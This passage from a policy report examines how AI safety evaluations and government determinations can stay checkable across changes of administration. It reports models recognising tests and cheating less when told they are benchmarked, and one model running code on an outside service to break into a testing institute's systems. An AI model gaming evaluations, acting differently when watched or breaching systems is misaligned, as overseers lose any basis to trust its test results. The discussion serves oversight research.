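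That paper also proposes a method that needs far less computation. The developer commits to the whole calculation, which takes about 6 milliseconds, and the checker inspects only selected parts. This reveals some of the weights and may miss a small alteration. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applied sampled proofs to a model with 70 billion parameters, though only in a single run, and *FlashProve-Next* (2026) attempts to make proofs practical for commercial AI services. The computation that proofs require is falling quickly, but for now secure hardware looks more realistic for a government.

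If the weights survive and the developer will hand them over, a new government can rerun the old test without either technology. The answers probably won't be identical, because models usually generate text partly at random and different chips round numbers differently. The government would therefore have to compare failure rates statistically.

### 300 trials and a new threshold

Suppose officials give a model 300 dangerous requests and it refuses all of them. Its true failure rate might still be above zero, since a model that rarely fails can get through 300 trials by luck. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^300, which equals 5% when p = 0.99%. A model that fails more than about 1% of the time would therefore have less than a 5% chance of refusing all 300 requests. Statisticians call this 1% the 95% upper bound on the failure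 rate.

Suppose a model completes 300 trials without a failure. If the government accepts any failure rate below 2%, the model passes comfortably. A new government might lower the limit to 0.5%, perhaps because millions of people now use the model and even rare failures add up. The model would no longer pass, although nobody has found an error in the data. A model that failed 0.5% of the time would have a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, so the test can't rule that rate out.

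The new verdict means that the evidence is insufficient, not that the model is dangerous. If the officials still had access to the same model, they could settle the matter by running more trials, for a total of 598 with no failures or about 950 with one. They could not work this out from a record that contained only the word "safe". Under *Fox*, a stricter limit would probably need less explanation than a challenge to the old findings, because the facts would be unchanged.

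The calculation depends on the trials being independent. If the 300 requests were really 30 requests with ten slight rewordings of each, the model might respond to all ten the same way. The test would then provide only about as much evidence as 30 independent trials, and the upper bound would rise to about 9.5%. An official can discover this only by reading the requests. The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test, whereas an attacker will deliberately look for others.

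### Safety cases

A safety case sets out this kind of reasoning in full, as a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The main claim rests on smaller claims, and each of those rests on evidence or an explicit assumption. In the example, the main claim is that the model refuses dangerous requests reliably enough. It depends on the result of the 300 trials, the assumptions that the trials were independent and resembled real use, and the choice of a 2% limit. A new government could reject the limit and keep the rest. If it doubted only that the trials resembled real use, it could commission new tests on that point.

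Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has much the same form. Its section on misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend, makes eight numbered claims. The third is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour generally and that Anthropic has failed to notice. Four smaller claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Anthropic also lists ways it might be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If that proved true, a reader would know to re-examine the claim based on tests of behaviour.

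An outsider can follow such an argument without being able to check the evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that section in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that the reviewers worked only from the report itself, and that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. METR expects different terms in future. A new government would reasonably give more weight to a reviewer who had seen the underlying data and could publish without anyone's permission.

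Government testers need outside review as well. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's classified assessments under Executive Order 14409 get no outside check, so no other experts can catch a mistake. It proposes having federally funded research centres such as MITRE's do the assessments, since they already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. The centres could later explain the old assessments to a new administration.

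### What an authentic record cannot settle

A government can verify every signature on an old evaluation and still refuse to act on it. Cryptography can stop officials from pretending that the test had a different result, but they have to give that result weight only if a statute or a court requires them to.

The result can also go out of date while the record remains authentic. If the developer trains the model further, the hash changes, showing that the old test covered a different model. A change is harder to notice if the developer leaves the weights alone but connects the model to a web browser, a bank account or a laboratory robot. The hash still matches, but the model can now do things that the testers never considered. The record therefore needs a hash of the settings and tools as well as the weights, and officials need to compare both.

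Attestation also doesn't improve a bad test. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) once accidentally made a cybersecurity test impossible to solve. In trying to cheat, the model went as far as running code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's systems, which set off a security alert. A secure chip would have attested to a score of zero on that test, and a successor who saw only the score might have concluded that the model was bad at hacking. The full transcript would have shown both the error in the test and the model's attempt to cheat.

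### Models that recognise tests

A test may also fail because the model detects that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This has become common in the most capable models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, warned that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that an evaluator was reading its reasoning.

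The trend extends to Chinese models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that they had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months.

A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it would anywhere else, so the 96% figure does not mean that 96% of the results are wrong. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), reports that Anthropic's own audit used tools to examine models' internal activity. The audit found that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for not reporting how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction, which a later government would need to know to correct an old score.

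Experimental results differ on the direction of the effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a small study that its author calls very tentative, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, the previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. An official who knew only the 7% figure would have underestimated how often Fable 5.2 cheated without that line by a factor of almost five.

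In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite bias. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved its success rate in opposite directions. Testing can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on what the model thinks the test is about, so no standard correction will work for every old result.

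This weakens the 300-trial example more than any change in the threshold could. The 1% upper bound applies to the model's failure rate under test conditions. If the model behaves differently when it detects no signs of a test, the bound is very weak evidence of its failure rate in ordinary use, however many trials officials run.

Comparisons between old and new models are also less reliable. The American and British institutes relied on such comparisons in 2024, and a later official might repeat the same test to see whether models have become safer. A better score could mean that they have, or that the newer model has learned to recognize the test. The second explanation is more likely if the questions have been public for years, because the newer model may have been trained on them.

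Old transcripts can help, since models often write down their suspicions that they are being tested, but transcripts are becoming less informative. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models had reached only about six minutes. A model that can do that much silently might also recognise a test without leaving a written trace. Having the weights is the best protection for a successor, which could then put the same model through a more realistic test or examine its internal activity with tools that did not exist when the first test was run.

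### Secret questions and open records

An evaluation is easiest to check when everything about it is public, but publishing the questions can ruin the test or help attackers, as it might with the NSA's benchmarks. If the questions stay secret, outsiders cannot judge whether the test was good. The White House has withheld even its unclassified testing framework.

As a compromise, the testing office can publish a hash of the questions on the day of the test and release the questions years later, when it has stopped using them. Anyone can then use the hash to confirm that they are the originals. Until the questions are released, as South and colleagues observe, a score on a secret test is "information-free in a vacuum", though it can still show that one model did better than another on the same hidden questions.

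Enclaves can keep the model secret from the owner of the questions, and the questions secret from the owner of the model. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) is a more recent attempt at the same problem. But someone independent still has to read the questions and judge whether they measure the right thing. Cleared reviewers could do this and sign their assessment, which would be logged next to the score.

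The secret material also has to survive a change of government. If only the testing office holds it, a new administration could lose it, destroy it or never release it. The office could deposit encrypted copies with the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress, and with a partner institute abroad. It should also fix the release date in the log when it runs the test, so that a later government that wanted to delay publication would have to do so openly.

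## What made determinations last or fail in these cases

Good records let a new government check an old determination, but they don't explain why some determinations fail within weeks and others last for decades. The table compares the outcomes of eleven decisions.

| Decision and instrument | Who reversed or reopened it | Time | Reasons required | Court review | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
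| Reporting duty for AI developers (executive order, 2023) | New president | 15 months | None | Not of the president's reasons | Finished reports and guidance |
| Rules for agencies' own AI (OMB memorandum, 2024) | OMB under a new president | 12 months | Few | Unlikely | Most testing and monitoring duties |
| Testing of AI models (voluntary agreements, 2024) | Nobody; new government revised the terms | Within 21 months | None | Probably unavailable | The testing, with few published results |
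| Claude for Pentagon use (authorisation and contract, 2025) | Same government | 8 months | Written finding of risk | Two courts disagreed | Anthropic's other business |
| Fable 5 as a security danger (export control letter, 2026) | Same government | 18 days | None published | Mostly excluded by statute | Anthropic's promises on future testing |
| Colorado AI Act (statute, 2024) | Legislators, under the same governor | 2 years | None | Constitutional challenges only | A replacement law |
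| Passive restraints in cars (rule, 1977) | New government | 4 years | Yes, after public comment | Court set the repeal aside | The requirement, until a new decision |
| Menaflex knee implant (clearance, 2008) | New FDA leaders | 27 months | Yes, after public comment | Court set the withdrawal aside | The clearance, but not its first owner |
| Mifepristone by mail (drug conditions, 2023) | FDA under a new government | 32 months | Yes, in detail | Conflicting rulings | The approval and, so far, the conditions |
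| Greenhouse gas danger (endangerment finding, 2009) | EPA under a later president | 16 years | Yes, after public comment | Pending | The evidence and the aircraft finding |
| Boeing 737 MAX (certificate, 2017) | Same government, after foreign regulators | 24 months | Evidence of danger | Not a factor | The aircraft's approval, after repairs |

In four of the eleven, no change of government took place between the decision and its reversal.

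### Four explanations

Legal form explains much of the difference in how hard these determinations were to reverse. President Trump revoked the 2023 AI order with a signature, whereas EPA needed almost 13 months to repeal the endangerment finding and is still defending the repeal in court. The FDA lost its case over Menaflex because it had skipped a required procedure. But a strong legal instrument makes reversal slow and expensive, which matters only if somebody wants to reverse the determination. Either side could have left the voluntary testing agreements within days, yet the new government kept them and signed three more. Colorado's legislators, by contrast, replaced a statute before it took effect.

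Publishing the evidence helps a determination last when a successor has to argue against that evidence. NHTSA could not explain why doubts about detachable seatbelts justified dropping airbags, and the FDA will have to deal with its own earlier findings if it tightens the rules on mifepristone. Nobody outside government can say much about whether Fable 5 was dangerous, because Commerce published no evidence either way. The endangerment finding fits this pattern worst. It had a huge public record, but EPA repealed it by denying that the agency had the authority to make the finding.

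Some politicians seem to value access to government records as protection in case they lose office. *Competing for transparency* (2015) studied 31 Mexican states and the Federal District and found that those with closer political competition passed laws on access to government information sooner. The timing best fitted the explanation that incumbents who might soon be in opposition wanted to be able to monitor their successors. By that logic, an American administration that expected to lose the next election would have a reason to publish its AI test results before leaving.

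A decision may also last because people have come to depend on it. Mifepristone's two manufacturers defended the 2023 conditions when the government would not. By then, millions of patients had used the drug, and a network of clinics and pharmacies provided it. *Persistent Unilateral Action*, a formal model of presidential policymaking, describes how a president acting alone can strengthen a weak interest group enough to soften later opposition. The endangerment finding again fits the pattern least well. EPA repealed it despite heavy investment in electric vehicles, and other businesses, including fuel companies, stood to gain from the repeal. Dependence therefore protects a decision best when the people who rely on it are organised and their opponents are weaker.

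The successor's own interest is the oldest of the four explanations. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (De Figueiredo, 2001) quotes Alexander Hamilton's warning that a successor often treats undoing a predecessor's work as "the best proof he can give of his capacity and desert". Interest can also preserve a policy, as when the Trump administration found a use for model testing after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The 737 MAX fits this explanation worst, because the administration had a commercial interest in keeping an American aircraft flying but grounded it within days of the second crash.

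Interest is also hard to test as an explanation, because observers tend to infer it from what a government did. Critics have accused the current administration of political motives both for reopening mifepristone's safety review and for delaying it. Since interest could explain either action, it doesn't help much in predicting which one a government will take.

The successor's interest probably matters most to whether anyone attempts a reversal, while legal form matters more to whether the attempt succeeds. But eleven prominent cases are weak evidence for a general rule, and most became prominent because somebody reopened them. Political scientists avoid some of this bias by studying whole populations of orders and agencies, including those nobody disturbed.

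### How long executive orders last

In *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, Thrower (2017) analysed executive orders from 1937 to 2013 using survival analysis, which estimates how the risk of an event changes over time. Thrower found that how long an order lasts depends on both fixed features of the order and later changes in the political climate. One hypothesis was that presidents whose party controls Congress sign less moderate orders, which successors are more likely to revoke.

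*Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024) extended the data to nearly 6,500 orders issued up to January 2021. Presidents never revoked 74% of the non-ceremonial orders. The average chance of revocation in the next full presidential term was 11%, and it was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party. Most revocations were made by a president of the same party as the one who issued the order, and in 29% of cases by the same president. The table's reversals within a single administration are therefore less unusual than they look.

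Lowande and Poznansky also found that presidents later revoked 21% of the orders whose effects were hard to undo, compared with 30% of the others. They called these effects "immutable" outcomes, and counted an order as having them if it released assets or information, physically moved or altered property, or assigned people or property to a particular purpose. They classified 63% of the orders by matching phrases in the titles and the rest by hand. In a trial on 200 orders, they agreed with each other 88.5% of the time.

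Declassification, for example, is hard to undo because a government cannot make information secret again once the public has read it. The same applies to a published safety test. By contrast, the reporting duty in the 2023 AI order had little lasting effect once Trump revoked the order.

These figures overstate how much policy survives, because an order can remain unrevoked long after anyone has stopped using it. In 1986 President Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's original data, and the White House described them as obsolete or inactive. The statistical results are also fragile. When Lowande and Poznansky corrected coding errors and repeated Thrower's analysis, the main results were similar, but adding or removing control variables could turn a positive effect into a negative one. The effect of disagreement between presidents held up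 best. It seems safe to conclude that a change of party raises the risk of revocation, but any precise estimate of the increase is less reliable.

### How long agencies last, and why politicians protect them

Federal agencies are less permanent than their reputation suggests. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) followed 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 of them (59%, though the article gives 62%) had ended by the close of the period. In its Cox survival model, an agency's risk of ending in a given year was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency was created. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action.

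An agency was most at risk of being abolished when one party had created it while controlling both Congress and the presidency, and the other party then won both. Lewis estimated that the combined changes more than tripled the risk. But an agency's work often continued after the agency was gone. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it moved the remaining functions to a new Surface Transportation Board.

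*The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004), a second study of nearly the same agencies, tested five ways in which Congress shields agencies from presidents: creation by statute, exemption from presidential reorganisation, exemption from normal OMB budget review, fixed terms for leaders, and limits on how many leaders may belong to one party. Each was associated with longer agency survival. Agencies created by statute were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to last 15 years than those created by executive action, and 20 to 30 points more likely to last 50.

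The evidence was weakest for fixed terms, and *Trump v. Slaughter* has since made them easier to override. Lewis thought shielded agencies last partly because their policies stay close to what Congress wants, but could not measure those policies and so had to assume this link. An agency can also survive but reverse its old decisions, as EPA did when it repealed its own finding.

CAISI has almost none of these protections. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004), which also used data on federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, found that the risk of termination peaks about five years after an agency starts work. For CAISI, founded in late 2023, that peak would come just before the presidential inauguration of January 2029. CAISI may be too small to resemble the agencies in these studies, but the timing is still a concern for anyone who wants its test records to outlast the next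 election.

The political scientist Terry Moe, whose work both Lewis and de Figueiredo discuss, explains why politicians build such protections. A group in power knows that its opponents may soon control whatever it creates, so it writes detailed laws, imposes rigid procedures, favours professional staff who will guard their independence, and gives courts a larger role. In Moe's view, this makes agencies worse at their jobs because their creators have to choose designs they would reject on technical grounds alone.

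The strategy works best where laws are hard to change. In a two-party parliamentary system, the next majority can repeal the law. Moe and a co-author therefore argue that politicians there do better to deliver benefits early, spread them widely and organise the people who receive them.

De Figueiredo questioned whether uncertainty always pushes politicians to protect their programmes from reversal, using two repeated games in which rival groups take turns in power. If both groups expect to win sometimes, and the gains from cooperation are large enough, each can leave the other's programmes alone in the hope of getting the same treatment later. When one group nearly always wins, only the weaker one protects its programmes, because it may not get another chance. When elections are close, both groups may protect their programmes or neither may. The theory does not predict which of these the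 two American parties would choose for AI, but it suggests they could agree to keep each other's safety evidence.

### Whether determinations should last

The strongest argument against durability is that elections are supposed to change what governments do. Lowande and Poznansky note that if a successor can easily reverse a policy, voters know whom to hold responsible and can expect quick results from voting that person out. Lewis worried that presidents would end up in charge of "a population of unresponsive immortals". How much AI risk to accept, and for what benefits, is partly a question of values, and officials have no special claim to be right about that because they decided first.

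A determination may also have been factually wrong. The FAA certified the 737 MAX without properly understanding its new software, and a law that made the certificate harder to suspend would have been disastrous. Gaikwad and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report's "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. An early determination about AI is more likely than most to be mistaken, because testers are still learning how to measure the risks.

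Even a correct determination about AI soon becomes obsolete, so a law that kept it in force for a full presidential term would often leave it applying to a product no longer on sale.

A reasonable reply is to preserve the evidence and let later governments revise the verdict. A new government could then apply a stricter or looser limit to old trials, but it couldn't hide what the trials found. Voters would keep their say over acceptable risk, and mistakes would be easier to find. This would have helped with Menaflex, where the official who overruled the reviewers left little record of why.

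Preserving the evidence behind a determination works less well when the decision has permanent effects. A later government can revise the determination on an open-weight model, but it cannot recall the copies or undo the harm if the model has already helped someone build a weapon. The evidence might show who made the mistake, but protection has to come from greater caution before release.

Evidence also does little for people who have no right to act on it. The federal government has required inventories of its AI systems since December 2020, and Gaikwad and colleagues point out that these inventories have outlasted the duty to tell people that AI had affected a decision about them. They found a similar imbalance in North Carolina, where they interviewed nine members of the state's AI council and compared the state's policies with those of other states. North Carolina's framework directs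 agencies to notify people who may be affected by AI, but says it creates no enforceable right. A benefits claimant there could read that an agency uses AI and still have no AI-specific way to challenge the result.

Businesses also object, because they cannot plan around a verdict that may change at any moment. A developer might spend heavily on safeguards that satisfy one administration and find that the next wants something else. Requiring notice, reasons and time to adjust would reduce that problem but slow urgent corrections. A government determined to ignore the evidence can still do so, as EPA did, by arguing that the law gives it no power to act.

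### When lasting procedures help the wrong successor

Moe's protections assume that a hostile successor will try to dismantle what it inherits. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, considers a successor that would rather keep the procedures and exploit them. The paper concerns governments that use AI to help make their own administrative decisions, such as who gets a benefit or which company to investigate. Its formal model has three stages:

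1. Legislators and agencies set safeguards, which change slowly. These limit how many versions of an action officials can submit for review, separate the reviewers from those who carry out the action, and let courts or appeal bodies reverse it quickly.
2. Under pressure to cut costs, the government decides how much of its work to put through AI-assisted review and how far to standardise that review. The two choices are linked, because staff can examine only so many borderline cases by hand. Wider use therefore requires more standard rules.
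3. A new executive inherits the system. It may be democratic, or it may be autocratic and want to weaken the checks on its power.

The review system turns an AI model's uncertain assessment of an action into either a pass, which lets the action go ahead, or a flag, which leads to delay, revision or a block. Many actions are neither clearly legal nor clearly illegal. In these cases, a successor can change the wording or order of steps in a flagged proposal and resubmit it until it passes. Peterson calls the line between a pass and a flag the "alignment surface", a term that has nothing to do with whether an AI model shares human goals.

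Suppose an executive wants to use a regulator against political opponents while appearing to follow the law. With human staff, it must persuade many officials to interpret the rules selectively, and any of them might refuse or talk to a journalist. A language model can process the cases without objecting and produce a plausible justification for each. Once officials have found wording that is accepted, they can reuse it elsewhere.

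The model has two routes to what Peterson calls democratic failure, in which nobody can reliably stop or reverse what the executive does. One is open abuse, which succeeds with probability F₀. Codification, meaning more standardised and better documented procedures, reduces F₀ because it makes violations easier to detect. The other is abuse within the rules, which succeeds with probability

1 − e^−(μ₀ + ηxs).

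Here x is the share of government work that goes through the system and s is the degree of codification. The risk that exists without the system is μ₀, and η measures how much the system adds to it. Stronger safeguards reduce both. Since failure can come by either route, its total probability is

1 − (1 − F₀)e^−(μ₀ + ηxs).

Some invented numbers show how codification can first help and then harm:

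| Codification | Open abuse succeeds | Abuse within the rules succeeds | Either succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5% | 53% |
| Half | 10% | 20% | 28% |
| Full | 5% | 33% | 36% |

The first round of codification prevents most of the blatant abuse. The second prevents little more, but it makes the system's responses more predictable, so a successor learns more from each attempt. Further codification starts to do harm once it adds more risk of abuse within the rules than it removes from blatant abuse. Whether a real government ever reaches that point depends on the size of these two changes in risk, which Peterson does not estimate.

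The result depends on the assumptions that each further step of codification deters fewer open abuses than the one before, and that clearer rules still leave plenty of unclear cases. Peterson accepts that if codification settles those cases fast enough, the danger may never appear. He does not test the paper's predictions, but other researchers could. One prediction is that where agencies rely heavily on standardised AI review, actions that pass review but provoke public dispute should become more common after a change of power.

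A budget crisis might lead a government to expand AI-assisted review faster than it can build safeguards. When the crisis passes, even a well-meaning successor may dismantle only part of the system, because rebuilding every workflow doesn't seem worth the effort. A later, less well-meaning government could then inherit the vulnerability.

In Peterson's model, records that let outsiders check a decision always reduce the risk, so Peterson does not conclude that governments should keep poor records. Stable criteria that insiders can learn to satisfy increase the risk, however, and reforms often introduce both together.

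### From public administration to approvals of AI models

Much of this applies only weakly to decisions about whether an AI model is safe. The danger Peterson describes grows with the number of routine decisions, and governments test few models. CAISI has done dozens of evaluations, whereas a benefits agency may decide thousands of cases a day. A decision about a leading model also attracts journalists, competitors and lawyers, so officials would find it harder to try one version after another unnoticed.

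An official who wanted to approve a favoured model could still change the instructions, the number of attempts or the scoring until the result looked acceptable. Changing the instructions alone can noticeably change a score, as it did when three governments tested Llama 3.1. If the test questions were fixed, a developer could get a similar result by training its model on them. More simply, officials could reclassify a system to escape the rules, as some federal agencies may have done in 2026.

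In other respects, approvals of AI models have the opposite problem from the one Peterson describes. The abusive government in Peterson's model wants its own actions to pass review, but a government that dislikes a developer may want that developer's product to fail. Clear criteria then protect the developer, because officials have to show which one the product did not meet. Anthropic had no such criteria to cite when Commerce restricted Fable 5. By Peterson's model, federal decisions about AI products still seem to be at the stage where more codification would do more good than harm.

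Peterson's safeguards would help at that stage too. A log of planned tests would keep an official from quietly repeating one until the model passed. Keeping the testers separate from the officials who decide on release would make the scores harder to manipulate, and a quick appeal would limit the damage if someone manipulated them anyway. The testing office could also change its questions regularly, so that developers could learn less from past tests, and keep the old questions on file so that later governments could check them.
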